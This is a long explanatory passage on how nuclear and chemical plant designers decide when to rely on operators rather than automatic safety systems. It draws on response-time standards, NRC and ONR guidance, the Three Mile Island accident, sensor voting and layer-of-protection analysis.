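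Practice may explain some of the differences between teams. Teams whose members said a lack of hands-on training had been a problem were slower to respond and missed more operations, though it is unclear whether they had received less training. More years of experience in power plants was associated with slightly faster responses, but not with significantly fewer missed operations.

The study did not count wrong actions, such as shutting off a pump that the plant needs. These are hard to count because operators can do the wrong thing in almost unlimited ways. Risk analysts have had the same difficulty, and Xing and colleagues note that studies of plant risk have generally left out such harmful actions, though some safety questions may require analysts to include them.

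The Three Mile Island accident shows how much this omission can matter. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but its indicator light did not show the valve's true position. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, say that the operators focused too much on not overfilling the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the reactor circuit. They cut off the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Someone who timed only their first action could have recorded a prompt response.

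Simulator training can contribute to such mistakes. In March 2010, an electrical fault damaged equipment at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. During the recovery, operators reset a protective relay too soon and sent power back into the faulty circuit, which started a second fire. Boring and Gertman found that earlier simulator sessions had taught the crew to expect the wrong response from the plant. The crew also failed to watch important instruments closely and act on them promptly.

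A crew given more time will not necessarily correct a mistake like this. A time-reliability curve falls steadily on the assumption that a crew becomes more likely to reach the right diagnosis as the minutes pass. But a crew that has accepted the wrong explanation may stop looking for another until an alarm or instrument reading contradicts it. Xing and colleagues therefore tell analysts to include the wait for that new information when they decide whether the crew has time to recover. If the contradictory reading appears after 25 minutes and the deadline is at 30, the crew has only five minutes to recognise and correct its mistake.

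## How does a nuclear designer decide that an action may be left to a person?

Designers first ask whether the plant needs the action. Bott and Haas explain that the draft American standard called an action "required" if the safety systems could not do their minimum job without it. Refilling the tank that feeds an emergency pump is one example. Operators may do other useful things after an accident, either to improve on that minimum or because events have gone beyond what anyone planned for. Only the required actions have to pass a time test, because the safety analysis credits no others.

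### The time calculation

The calculation starts from the harm and works back towards the operator:

1. Calculate when the plant would exceed a design limit, such as a maximum temperature, if nobody acted.
2. Subtract the time that equipment and physical processes need to take effect. A standby pump has to start, and its water then has to bring the temperature down.
3. Subtract the delay between the start of the event and the first alarm. What remains is the time available.
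4. Set aside a minimum time for diagnosis.
5. Set aside the time for carrying out the action.
6. If the diagnosis and the action do not fit into the time available, automate the action or change the design.

The figures for steps 4 and 5 come from ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), the edition of the standard whose basis the NRC's advisers disputed. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard's values as follows, where n is the number of separate manipulations in the action, such as turning a switch or closing a valve.

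| Class of event | Expected frequency per reactor | Diagnosis (minutes) | Action (minutes) | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Limiting | Once in 100 to a million years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

Suppose an infrequent event would push a temperature past its limit after 30 minutes. The first alarm sounds after one minute, and the standby pump needs four minutes to take effect, so the operators have 25 minutes to start it. Starting the pump takes three manipulations. The standard requires ten minutes for diagnosis and six for the action, 16 in all, so the designer may leave the pump to the operators, with nine minutes to spare.

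If the same fault were rare enough to count as a limiting event, the operators would need 20 minutes for diagnosis and eight for the action, three minutes more than they have. Replacing the three manipulations with one switch would save only two minutes, so the designer would have to start the pump automatically or gain time another way, perhaps by adding water so that the temperature rises more slowly.

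Lee and colleagues say the values reflect simulator measurements sponsored by EPRI and the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, taken at the 95% level and pooled from various pressurised water reactors. They are minimums for the designer, and ANS did not intend them as target times in procedures or training. A crew that could start the pump after six minutes need not wait until the sixteenth. The criteria also cover only events that lead to an automatic reactor trip, so a designer cannot use them to assign the shutdown itself to a person.

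### A broken letdown line

Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean plant designer KEPCO E&C, applied these values to a real licensing question. A letdown line continuously draws some of the reactor's coolant out of the main circuit, for example to clean it. If the line breaks outside the containment building, hot radioactive coolant pours into a neighbouring building until a valve closes. Lee and colleagues assumed that the operator could stop the leak with one manipulation.

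Under the standard, that takes seven minutes if the break is a frequent event, 14 if it is infrequent and 26 if it is limiting. Korean analysts classed it as frequent but assumed 30 minutes, as they did for events of every class. The same break counted as infrequent in Combustion Engineering's System 80, the American design on which the Korean plants were modelled, and the NRC allowed credit for operator action after ten minutes.

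There were therefore four defensible times for closing one valve, 7, 10, 14 and 30 minutes. The NRC allowed ten minutes, four fewer than the standard's figure for an infrequent event. Much of the spread comes from a judgement about how often such pipes break, which has little to do with how quickly a person can recognise the leak. The 1982 simulator experiments had already cast doubt on a link between the two, since crews responded fastest to the event in the most severe class.

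Lee and colleagues also favor the designer slightly by counting the seven minutes from the break, whereas the standard starts the diagnosis period at the alarm. If the alarm came three minutes after the break, the operator would finish at minute ten.

In a later Korean study, *Analysis on a Letdown Line Break Event for OPR1000 Plant Using SPACE*, Ro, Lee and colleagues used two computer programs to calculate how much coolant would leak if no operator acted. An automatic signal closed the valves after about 22 minutes in one calculation and 25 in the other. By then 32 to 34 tonnes of coolant had escaped, and about eight tonnes of it had flashed into steam, which matters for the radiation dose outside. Ro and colleagues had deliberately chosen starting conditions that delayed the signal.

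The average leak was about 1.4 tonnes a minute. At that rate, an operator who closed the valve at minute seven would limit the loss to about ten tonnes, and one who closed it at minute 14 would limit it to about 20. These figures are rough and probably a little low, because the pressure driving the leak is highest at the start. If the analysis cannot credit operator action before minute 30, the operator makes no difference, because the automatic signal comes first, and the analysis must count the whole 32 to 34 tonnes.

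The safety margin is the gap between a calculated result and the limit it must not exceed. Suppose the dose limit corresponded to a leak of 40 tonnes. Crediting the operator at minute 14 would leave a margin of 20 tonnes, while giving no credit would leave six to eight. The plant and crew are the same in both cases, so the stricter assumption doesn't make the plant more dangerous. But the owner has less room to make other changes and still show that the plant meets the limit, and might have to accept a tighter limit on radioactivity in the coolant or pay to have the valve close automatically sooner.

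Lee and colleagues conclude that 30 minutes is too conservative for the more common events. They are right that it reduces the calculated margin. But recovering that margin is useful only if crews would close the valve in time, and the researchers did not time any crews. They also say that someone should check whether the standard's values suit the Korean plants, and that operators would need clearer alarm procedures. Their evidence that the NRC accepts the standard is a catalogue of documents cited in American regulations, which is weaker than an endorsement.

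The leak may also be hard to diagnose, even though the response is a single manipulation. In the calculations by Ro and colleagues, the reactor kept running for 19 to 22 minutes before it tripped. To close the valve at minute seven, an operator would have to recognise the leak from subtler signs than a trip, such as falling pressure and heaters that had switched on to restore it.

### Allowing for a mistake

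The time test assumes that the operator acts correctly, so the standard also limits the consequences of an error. As quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the standard lets a designer rely on an operator only where an error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. This condition parallels the rule that a plant must withstand the worst single equipment failure.

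In the pump example, the operator might turn the second of the three switches the wrong way and send the water to a drain. The design passes if another pump makes up the loss, or if the crew has time to notice and correct the error before the temperature reaches its limit. If neither is true, the designer can't leave the action to a person, even if crews perform it quickly in training.

Newer American guidance, a handbook for reviewers (NRC, 2016), expresses the spare time as a margin, which is the time available minus the time required. The margin is acceptable if it covers the longest time that operators would need to recover from any one credible error. In the pump example, the margin of nine minutes is enough if finding and reversing the wrong switch takes six minutes, but not if it takes 12. Reviewers look more closely at complex situations and at small margins, and the guidance gives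 less than 30 minutes as an example of a small one. They would therefore look more closely at a case where the crew needs 12 minutes and has 35, because the margin is only 23 minutes.

A single wrong manipulation is a fairly mild error compared with the mistaken diagnosis at Three Mile Island. The IAEA's design requirements, which ONR quotes in its guide, address misdiagnosis more directly. Where a plant relies on manual action, they call for an assessment of how operators could make the event worse by misusing equipment or misjudging what recovery is necessary.

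### When a plant replaces automation with a person

Owners of working plants also make this choice. They sometimes find that equipment cannot do what the safety analysis assumes, and a new instruction to the operators is usually quicker and cheaper than new pipework. In October 1997 the NRC warned American plant owners that a growing number of them were crediting operators in place of automatic equipment, or changing the times allowed for operator actions, often without considering how people would perform.

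The NRC's position was that manual action could not replace automatic protection of a safety limit. Owners could sometimes rely on operators in place of other automatic actions, but the NRC expected few such cases to succeed and wanted the owner to repair the automatic equipment promptly. When it reviewed a proposal, it typically looked at:

- the exact actions that operators would take
- heat, radiation or other harsh conditions where they would work
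- the routes they would use to get there and back
- the written procedures
- training and any special qualifications
- extra people or equipment they would need
- the information that would tell the control room that the action was necessary and had worked
- whether operators could recover from credible errors, and how long that would take
- how much the action mattered to the plant's overall risk.

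Speed is only one item on this list. A crew that can open a valve within four minutes during training might be unable to reach it after an accident because steam has filled the corridor.

At the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota, an emergency pipe was supposed to bring river water to the cooling pumps after an earthquake. A test in November 1995 showed that the pipe delivered less water than the safety report stated, even with the river at its normal level. The owner decided to have operators shut off the cooling supply to non-essential equipment so that the remaining water would be enough.

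The operators needed time to do this, so the owner assumed that an ordinary intake canal, not qualified to withstand earthquakes, would keep supplying water for at least an hour after one, and that the river would not drop to its low level during that hour. The NRC objected to relying on the canal because nobody had evaluated its use, and to relying on the operators because they could forget a step or shut off the wrong equipment, which could cause failures that the safety report had never considered. It took enforcement action against the owner, including a civil penalty.

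The time available at Prairie Island thus depended on an assumption about a canal. A generous allowance for diagnosis would not have helped if the earthquake had blocked the canal in the first minute. The first step of the calculation, estimating the time available, therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the operators' speed.

At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the difficulty was the switch from injecting stored water to recirculating it after a loss-of-coolant accident, the same task that had helped to prompt Issue B-17. The NRC had approved a semi-automatic system in which some valves moved by themselves and operators carried out more than ten manual actions after an alarm showed that the storage tank was low. In March 1996 the owner changed the emergency procedures, creating what the NRC called an essentially new design for the switchover. The new design gave operators less time, assuming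 11.3 minutes for a small break, and in some cases interrupted the flow of water to the core.

The NRC found too little evidence that crews could finish in the worst case, in which a valve between the tank and the pumps failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the owner had timed its crews without the extra steps the failure would require. The analysis had also left out credible mistakes that could slow the crew.

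If the new procedure still involved at least 11 manipulations, the 1994 standard would require 12, 14 or 16 minutes for the action alone, depending on the class of event. All three exceed the 11.3 minutes available, even with no time for diagnosis. The NRC did not publish this calculation and was using the 1984 edition, but its complaint about missing evidence is consistent with the result.

In both cases the NRC decided that the owner had raised an "unreviewed safety question". The term covered changes that might make an accident more likely or more harmful, create a new kind of accident or reduce a margin of safety. An owner needed the NRC's approval to make such a change.

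Adding manual work did not always raise this question. Another plant had changed the equipment that takes samples after an accident, so that operators needed more steps to start it. The NRC did not object, because a mistake would barely affect the consequences of an accident and the plant had other ways to take samples. Later NRC guidance made this grading by risk explicit. Changes to high-risk human actions get a detailed review of how people would perform them, and changes to low-risk actions get little or none.

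### Timing the real crews

The failures at Salem were largely failures of testing, and the NRC's 2016 guidance calls for much more testing before a plant may credit a manual action. Analysts first divide the action into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure or checking a valve, and estimate how long each will take. They may count only the alarms and controls that would still work during the event. They must also assume the smallest crew that the plant's licence allows, or show that extra people would arrive in time.

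A separate group then checks the estimate, using at least two methods if the situation is complex or the margin is small. Finally, operating crews perform the action in real time in a simulator of the plant, and the people timing them compare the results with the time available. At an existing plant, every crew takes part.

The action has to pass two tests. The crews' average time must be no longer than the analysts' estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin for correcting an error must be less than the time available. Suppose operators have 25 minutes, the estimate is 16 minutes and the margin is five. Four crews finish in 12, 14, 15 and 21 minutes. Their average of 15.5 minutes passes the first test, but the slowest crew needs 26 minutes with the margin added, so the action fails. The owner must change the design or the way operators carry out the action, and should consider automation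 if no manual method succeeds.

This method no longer depends on the fixed diagnosis times in the 1994 standard. The NRC still accepts the way the standard divides up a task, but cautions that its times may be inaccurate for new control rooms because the supporting tests used analog controls. Measured times also have a weakness, because crews in a simulator expect trouble. The margin covers one error but may not cover the effect of surprise. A British analyst with the same four crews would have to assume that they did nothing until minute 30, and so would reject the action without timing them.

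The NRC expects the owner to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the action as crews, designs, procedures and training change over the years. The owner need not repeat the full set of simulator trials.

### Exceptions to the 30 minutes

The British rule also allows exceptions, but a fast crew is not enough to justify one. ONR strongly expects new plants to meet the 30-minute rule as far as is reasonably practicable, a British legal test that weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. If an existing plant falls short, the licensee must explain why it cannot reasonably make the safety system automatic before it argues from what the operators can do.

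For a claim of early action, ONR looks for an alarm that operators can't easily miss or misread and a simple response set out in their instructions. The control room must also show them whether the response has worked. Operators may hesitate over a rare step that could cost the company a great deal of money. Someone who knows how to shut down a plant in 30 seconds may still spend ten minutes making sure that the shutdown is necessary. ONR therefore wants regular training that concentrates on the decision to act.

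The case for an exception to the thirty-minute rule is strongest when the operator has hardly anything to diagnose. The crane driver in ONR's example meets nearly every condition in ONR's guide for actions that people take on the spot. Stopping the crane takes one simple movement, and the driver can see at once whether it has worked. Allowing thirty minutes for diagnosis would serve no purpose here, and it would give designers a reason to automate a task that the driver does well.

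The case for relying on a control room operator is weaker when a letdown line breaks. The valve may be as easy to operate as the crane's controls, but falling pressure can have several causes, and closing the wrong valve would not stop the leak. A licensee would need to show that an alarm or instrument would clearly identify the letdown line as the source within the first few minutes. With that indication, the seven or 14 minutes in the American standard might be reasonable.

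Some responses protect people without bringing the plant under control. At nuclear sites that process chemicals, the planned response to a fault may be for workers to leave the area, sometimes after making the equipment safe. ONR accepts claims of less than 30 minutes for this if the licensee's analysis supports the figure. Whenever a licensee cannot support a claim about what operators will do, it has to change the claim, the plant or how it runs the plant.

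## What may operators do during the period, and what if the automatic system fails?

A design that passes every time test needs no help from operators in the first minutes. But operators are still in the control room and can put the plant at risk by using the controls. The British rule therefore combines its 30-minute requirement with a ban on designs that let operators cancel a correct safety action.

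ONR says that during the 30 minutes, operators should be unable to disable or moderate a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. For example, if low pressure in the reactor circuit has started an emergency pump, the stop switch and flow control should have no effect while the pressure stays below its limit. The ban covers the flow control because reducing the flow to a trickle can do as much harm as stopping the pump.

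Operators may start a safety system early, as long as this does not impair its overall action. If the system fails, they may restore it or bring the plant to a safe state in another way. IEEE 603, an American engineering standard that NRC guidance cites, requires control rooms to have controls for starting automatic protective actions by hand.

An owner may also want operators to act early for commercial reasons, perhaps to shorten an outage. ONR accepts this if the owner can show that the action could not negate a working safety system. If a safety case relies on operators to support a safety system within the 30 minutes, ONR wants a direct indication that the demand has arisen and that the system has responded correctly.

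### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with a loss of feedwater, the same kind of upset as in the earlier example. As the reactor circuit heated up, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened.

| Time after the feedwater pumps stopped | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor tripped automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed, but stuck open |
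| 2 minutes | Two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 3,800 litres of water a minute |
| 4 to 5 minutes | An operator stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute |
| 5 to 6 minutes | Water in the reactor circuit began to boil |
| 8 minutes | An operator opened two closed valves that were blocking the emergency feedwater |
| 1 hour 13 minutes | Operators began to shut down the pumps that circulated water through the core |
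| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators closed a second valve in line with the stuck one, which ended the leak |

The operator cut back the emergency pumps because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which he took to mean that the reactor had too much water. The crew had learned in training to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. Soon afterwards, steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the level kept rising while the reactor was losing water. The NRC listed the misleading level in an early bulletin on the accident.

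Other instruments gave better evidence of a leak. The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which should have alerted the crew. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one procedure listed 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. But the pipe was usually hot because of a small existing leak, so the crew discounted the reading. The valve's indicator light was misleading because it showed only that the power holding the valve open was off, not that the valve had closed. About 100 alarms sounded within minutes.

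In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 120,000 litres of water, an average of 1,200 litres a minute. It escaped through the stuck valve and through a line the operators were using to drain what they thought was excess water. The two emergency pumps could supply three times as much as was being lost, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the loss. If the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

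A rule that only limits reliance on operators would not have prevented this, because emergency injection started automatically after two minutes. A safety analysis that assumed no operator action for 10 or 30 minutes would have treated both pumps as running throughout that period, leaving out the possibility that someone might turn one off.

A lock of the British kind would probably have kept the water flowing. The pumps had started because the pressure was low, and it was still falling when the operator cut them back, so the condition that had started them still held. The lock would have given the crew much longer to find the leak, though it would not have closed the relief valve or corrected their diagnosis. It would have been useless if the designers had tied it to the water level in the pressuriser, the same reading that misled the operators.

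The blocked feedwater is an argument for letting operators repair a failed system. The emergency feedwater pumps started on time, but closed valves kept the water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes, which made little difference in this accident. In another accident the same repair could save the plant, but a rule that barred operators from touching anything for 30 minutes would forbid it.

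### When the demand is false

The Three Mile Island crew had some reason to worry about overfilling. If emergency injection starts by mistake in a healthy reactor, the pressuriser can fill and force water out through the safety valves. One of those valves may then stick open and cause a real loss of coolant. According to an industry paper reviewed in NRC (2008), operators have only a few minutes, possibly less than ten, to recognise the mistake and either stop the injection or make a suitable relief valve available.

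Cutting back the pumps while the pressuriser fills is therefore right in one event and disastrous in another. The British principle forbids operators from cancelling a safety action only when the action is correct, but a lock cannot tell whether the signal it receives is correct. If a faulty sensor keeps triggering injection, the lock also stops the operators from ending it. The ban works well only if false demands are rare.

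A spurious trip, an automatic shutdown when there was no real danger, creates its own risks. The plant has to remove decay heat while equipment stops, starts and changes over. Pipes and vessels go through another temperature change. Operators can also learn to ignore true signals after repeated false ones, as they did with the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island.

Designers reduce both false and missed trips by making several sensors vote. Suppose, using invented rates, that sensors fail independently and each has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of signalling danger when there is none.

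| The plant trips if danger is signalled by | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer can make one kind of error rare only by nearly doubling the other. A two-out-of-three vote makes both rare. It gives the wrong answer if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

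3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

This is about three times as high as a pair of sensors' best figure for either error, but less than one-sixtieth of the pair's worst figure. The advantage disappears while a technician is testing one of the three sensors. The designer must decide whether, during the test, either remaining sensor can trip the plant alone, which makes false trips more likely, or both must agree, which makes missed trips more likely.

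### One fault in every channel

The most serious objection to relying on automatic systems is that they can also fail, sometimes all at once. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. In the voting example, suppose that 5% of the missed dangers come from a fault that affects all three sensors, such as a calibration error. This adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a missed trip, raising it from 0.03% to about 0.08%. A fourth sensor with the same calibration error would not remove the added risk.

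In 1969, American regulators were already asking reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. Software has made them harder to rule out. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for licence reviewers, explains that a design mistake can stay hidden through normal testing until unusual conditions trigger it in every channel. Channels that run identical copies of a program are especially vulnerable, because they will probably all produce the same wrong result. Engineers cannot fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail, unless the device is fairly simple. Digital systems may also share networks, power supplies and displays that older plants kept separate.

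The NRC has treated these failures as beyond the design basis since 1993, so analysts may use realistic assumptions instead of conservative ones. For the events in the plant's safety analysis, they work out what would happen if the digital protection system failed at the same time. They also have to consider the opposite fault, in which the system starts an unneeded safety action.

The applicant must then show that the common-cause failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds little to the plant's risk. If the failure is a significant risk and other measures are inadequate, the plant needs a diverse backup, a separate means of protection that is unlikely to share the fault. Since 1993, NRC policy has not required the backup to meet the special standards for safety equipment, but it must be good enough to work reliably in the conditions of the event.

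Operators must also have displays and controls, independent of the digital system, for starting the most important safety functions by hand. An applicant may propose another arrangement if it keeps the plant just as safe. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners widened the policy to let applicants use risk estimates to argue that they do not need a diverse automatic backup.

### When a person may be the backup

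The American policy accepts a manual backup if operators can act "within an acceptable timeframe". This is consistent with a rule that credits no operator action in the first minutes, because a backup can be useful even if it is much less reliable than the system it supports. Suppose the automatic system fails once in 10,000 demands, the rate the NRC staff assumed in Issue B-17, and the crew then fails to replace it one time in ten. The plant would be unprotected once in 100,000 demands, compared with once in ten if it relied on the crew alone.

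The calculation is valid only if the fault leaves the crew able to respond. If the same software drives both the protection system and the control room displays, operators may see normal readings while the plant overheats. The independent displays are therefore as important as the independent controls.

In the 2008 paper, the industry proposed a way to estimate how quickly crews could provide this backup. The time available would have to exceed the time required, with both estimated realistically and the result checked in a simulator. The industry also suggested that diagnosis would take hardly any time if two separate alarms led the crew straight to a procedure. Opening two valves and starting a pump could count as one manipulation if the controls were together on one screen.

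These assumptions greatly affect the time required. For the pump described earlier, which takes three manipulations to start, the 1994 American standard required 16 minutes for an infrequent event. Under the industry's proposal, the same task could take as little as two minutes, one to respond to the alarms and one to operate the controls.

NRC staff doubted that operators could diagnose an event almost instantly, because an accident combined with a common-cause failure would set off a cascade of alarms. They also noted that the displays might fail only in part. They wanted real-time simulator trials, questioned why the industry would leave validation until after a plant was licensed, and asked what would happen if the trials failed. The crew at Three Mile Island had plenty of alarms and still did not identify the leak, which supports the staff's view. The NRC's 2016 guidance, which includes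 timed trials and a margin for correcting an error, is much closer to what the staff wanted than to the industry's proposal.

### The AP1000's second protection system

The AP1000, a pressurised water reactor designed by Westinghouse, has a backup called the diverse actuation system, which uses no software and works separately from the main protection system. Zhan and Zhang (2016), in *PSA Application in the Diverse Actuation System Design*, used a model of the plant's risk to decide which functions such a backup should have.

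They first calculated how often each kind of event would lead to core damage without the backup. Six kinds exceeded their threshold of once in ten million years of operation, so they chose backup functions that would help in those events. Part of the design was already fixed, because American regulations require every pressurised water reactor to have equipment, separate from its normal trip system, that automatically starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to trip.

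For events that begin inside the plant at power, the modelled total is about 3.8 core damage accidents per million reactor-years without the backup and about 0.23 with it, a sixteenfold reduction. About half of the risk without the backup came from ordinary upsets such as turbine trips, which occur 1.4 times a year in the model. The backup removed more than 99% of this risk. It made no difference for the largest pipe breaks, but these are very rare. All these figures come from a model, and the improvement depends on the assumption that the two protection systems seldom fail together.

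Most of the backup functions start automatically, and operators can also start them by hand. Zhan and Zhang made three functions manual only: opening valves to lower the reactor's pressure, letting water flow into the reactor from a large tank, and recirculating water that has collected in the containment building. The plant would need these three only if it lost all its other means of cooling, which is very rare. Some of them use squib valves, which open with an explosive charge. A squib valve that opened by mistake would breach the reactor circuit.

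The model's figures support this choice. When a large set of the pressure-lowering valves opens by mistake, the chance of core damage is about 1 in 2,200. For the ordinary upsets, which include spurious reactor trips, it is about 1 in 730,000 without the backup system and 1 in 400 million with it. The designer can therefore accept some false reactor trips in return for a more reliable shutdown, but has good reason to make those valves hard to open by mistake.

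Operators may not get a reliable cue to use the manual functions. Zhan and Zhang give the example of a low water level shown on the main protection system's display, but if a common-cause failure had disabled that system, its display might be wrong too. The operators would then depend on their emergency procedures and on the independent displays that American policy requires.

### Buying time with stored water

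Designers can also make a plant depend less on fast operators and reliable equipment. The AP1000 cools its core after an accident mainly with passive systems. Water circulates naturally through a heat exchanger and gives up its heat to a large tank inside the containment building. If the reactor circuit loses water, other tanks can refill it by gravity. The heat eventually passes through the steel containment vessel, while water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and evaporates.

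American reviewers expect a passive plant to manage unaided for 72 hours, and much of that time comes from the amount of water it stores. Decay heat is about 6% of full power just after a trip and falls to roughly half a percent within a day. Suppose it averages 20 megawatts over three days. Heating and evaporating a tonne of water takes about 2.6 billion joules, so the plant would use about 28 tonnes an hour, or 2,000 tonnes in 72 hours. A 30-minute supply at that average rate would be only 14 tonnes, though a real plant would need more because decay heat is highest at the start.

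A passive plant still needs a few automatic actions at the start of an event. The control rods must drop, and valves must open to let the water flow. Some equipment moves to its safe state when it loses power. Control rods, for example, fall when the magnets holding them switch off. Some valves, however, need a signal and stored energy, so the AP1000 has a diverse actuation system as well as its tanks.

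The ban on cancelling a correct safety action also remains necessary. Operators who need not act for three days could still misunderstand a water level and close a valve in the fifth minute. The main benefit of the 72 hours is that the crew has time to establish what happened, and people outside the plant have time to bring pumps and fuel, before the first essential manual task, such as refilling a tank.

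## How do chemical and oil plants choose between an alarm and an automatic trip?

Hazards in refineries and chemical plants develop at very different speeds. A compressor may overheat within minutes, while a storage tank may take hours to overflow. The industry has no equivalent of the nuclear 30-minute rule, so engineers estimate how fast each hazard would develop and how likely an operator would be to stop it in time. A serious hazard often gets both an alarm and an automatic trip, and the more credit the designer gives the operator, the less reliable the trip has to be.

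### Layers of protection

Suppose a pump feeds flammable liquid into a vessel through a control valve. A typical design has several layers of protection, which act in this order:

1. The normal control system measures the level and adjusts the control valve to keep it steady.
2. If the level rises too far, an alarm sounds and an operator stops the pump.
3. If the level keeps rising, a safety instrumented system closes a separate shutdown valve.
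4. If the pressure becomes too high, a relief valve opens and sends some of the contents to a safe place, such as a flare that burns them.
5. If liquid escapes, a wall around the vessel, known as a bund, stops it from spreading.

*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) treats the first three layers as prevention. Containment and emergency response only limit harm once something has gone wrong.

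HSE describes a safety instrumented system as having sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final devices such as valves that bring the process to a safe state. Designers keep it separate from normal control because a fault in normal control may have caused the danger. If the control valve has stuck open, a trip that relies on closing the same valve will fail too.

### Dividing up the process safety time

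Process safety time is the time from a failure in the process or its control system until the hazardous event, assuming that the safety system does nothing. This definition comes from BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard for safety instrumented systems. In an invented example, a control valve sticks open and the vessel would overflow 40 minutes later, so the process safety time is 40 minutes.

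| Minutes after the valve sticks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 | The high-level alarm sounds |
| 23 | The operator has stopped the pump |
| 36 | If nobody has acted, the level reaches the trip's set point |
| 37 | The shutdown valve has closed |
| 40 | If the trip has failed too, the vessel overflows |

The operator has 28 minutes between the alarm and the trip's set point, and needs 15: one to notice the alarm, ten to decide what to do and four to stop the pump. The trip takes one minute to act, and there are four minutes between its set point and the overflow. A slower operator might still prevent the overflow if the trip failed, but designers usually want the operator to finish before the trip shuts the process down.

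An article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) divides the process safety time in the same way, into the time before the trip point and the time left for the trip to work. TheSECOND part must cover the response times of the sensor, the logic and the final device. A temperature sensor inside a protective sleeve can take 5 to 40 seconds to register a change. A shutdown valve takes roughly half a second to two seconds to close for each inch of its diameter, so a 20-inch valve may need 40 seconds.

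Engineers don't always start the clock at the failure. Akintoye and Harrow start it at the alarm, and make a first estimate by dividing the distance to the danger by the speed of approach:

process safety time = (design limit − alarm set point) ÷ rate of change

In one case, a compressor's alarm sounds when the gas leaving it reaches 80°C, and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute, the process safety time would be ten minutes. Temperatures and pressures rarely change at a steady rate, so the analysts checked each estimate with a computer simulation of the plant. In the vessel example, counting from the alarm would shorten the process safety time from 40 minutes to 32, so the analyst must state when that time starts before applying a rule that gives the operator a fraction of it.

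### How reliable must the trip be?

In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an upset will start, multiply that by each independent layer's probability of failure on demand, and compare the result with a target frequency. Suppose the control valve sticks open once in ten years, and the company will accept an overflow once in 10,000 years. The other layers must then reduce the frequency a thousandfold. Relief valves would not help, since they protect against high pressure and the danger here is liquid spilling out.

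If the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten and the trip fails one time in 100, the expected frequency is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

Without credit for the alarm, the trip has to supply the whole reduction and may fail only once in 1,000 demands.

These inputs are realistic. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which British industry and regulators produced after the Buncefield explosion, allows analysts to assume no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for an ordinary control system. For an accident that could kill between two and ten people, its risk table treats a frequency between once in 10,000 years and once in a million years as tolerable only if the owner has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An owner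 who met the target in the example would therefore still have to consider affordable improvements.

Making a trip ten times more reliable can be expensive. Suppose a shutdown valve seizes once in 50 years, and nobody discovers the fault until the next annual test. On average it stays seized for half a year, so it is out of action 1% of the time. Ignoring failures of the sensor and logic, the trip then reduces risk a hundredfold. To reach a thousandfold reduction with the same valve, the plant would have to test it about every five weeks, which might interrupt production each time.

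The designer could instead put two valves in line, so that either can stop the flow. If 5% of the failures affect both valves at once, the pair is out of action about 0.06% of the time, which narrowly meets the stricter target. Most of that 0.06% comes from these shared failures, so a third identical valve would add little. The sensor and logic would need similar improvements.

Crediting the alarm also reduces how often the trip has to act. In the example, the operator deals with nine upsets out of ten, so the shutdown valve is needed once a century instead of once a decade. An operator may also recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, consider this a good reason to use people for some responses. IPL stands for independent protection layer.

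### When an alarm earns credit

A control room may have thousands of alarms, but most get no credit as layers of protection. *Using Alarms as a Layer of Protection*, from the consultancy exida, requires a layer to be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. The vessel therefore needs one alarm for high level with a known response, and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. The company running the plant also needs records showing that the response works.

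Independence is often the hardest condition to meet. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor that controls the valve, a sensor stuck at a low reading will let the vessel overfill without setting off the alarm. Bridges and colleagues apply the same principle to people. If an operator's mistake starts the upset, the analyst can't count on the same operator to correct it, because the tiredness or misunderstanding that caused the mistake may still be there.

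The Process Safety Leadership Group lets the cause and the protection share some elements, but it limits the credit to a factor of ten and requires the analyst to show enough independence between them. If a tank's gauge fails, the person who normally controls the filling may still get credit for responding to a separate high-level alarm. If that person forgets to stop the filling, the analyst may have to give no credit for their response to a later alarm.

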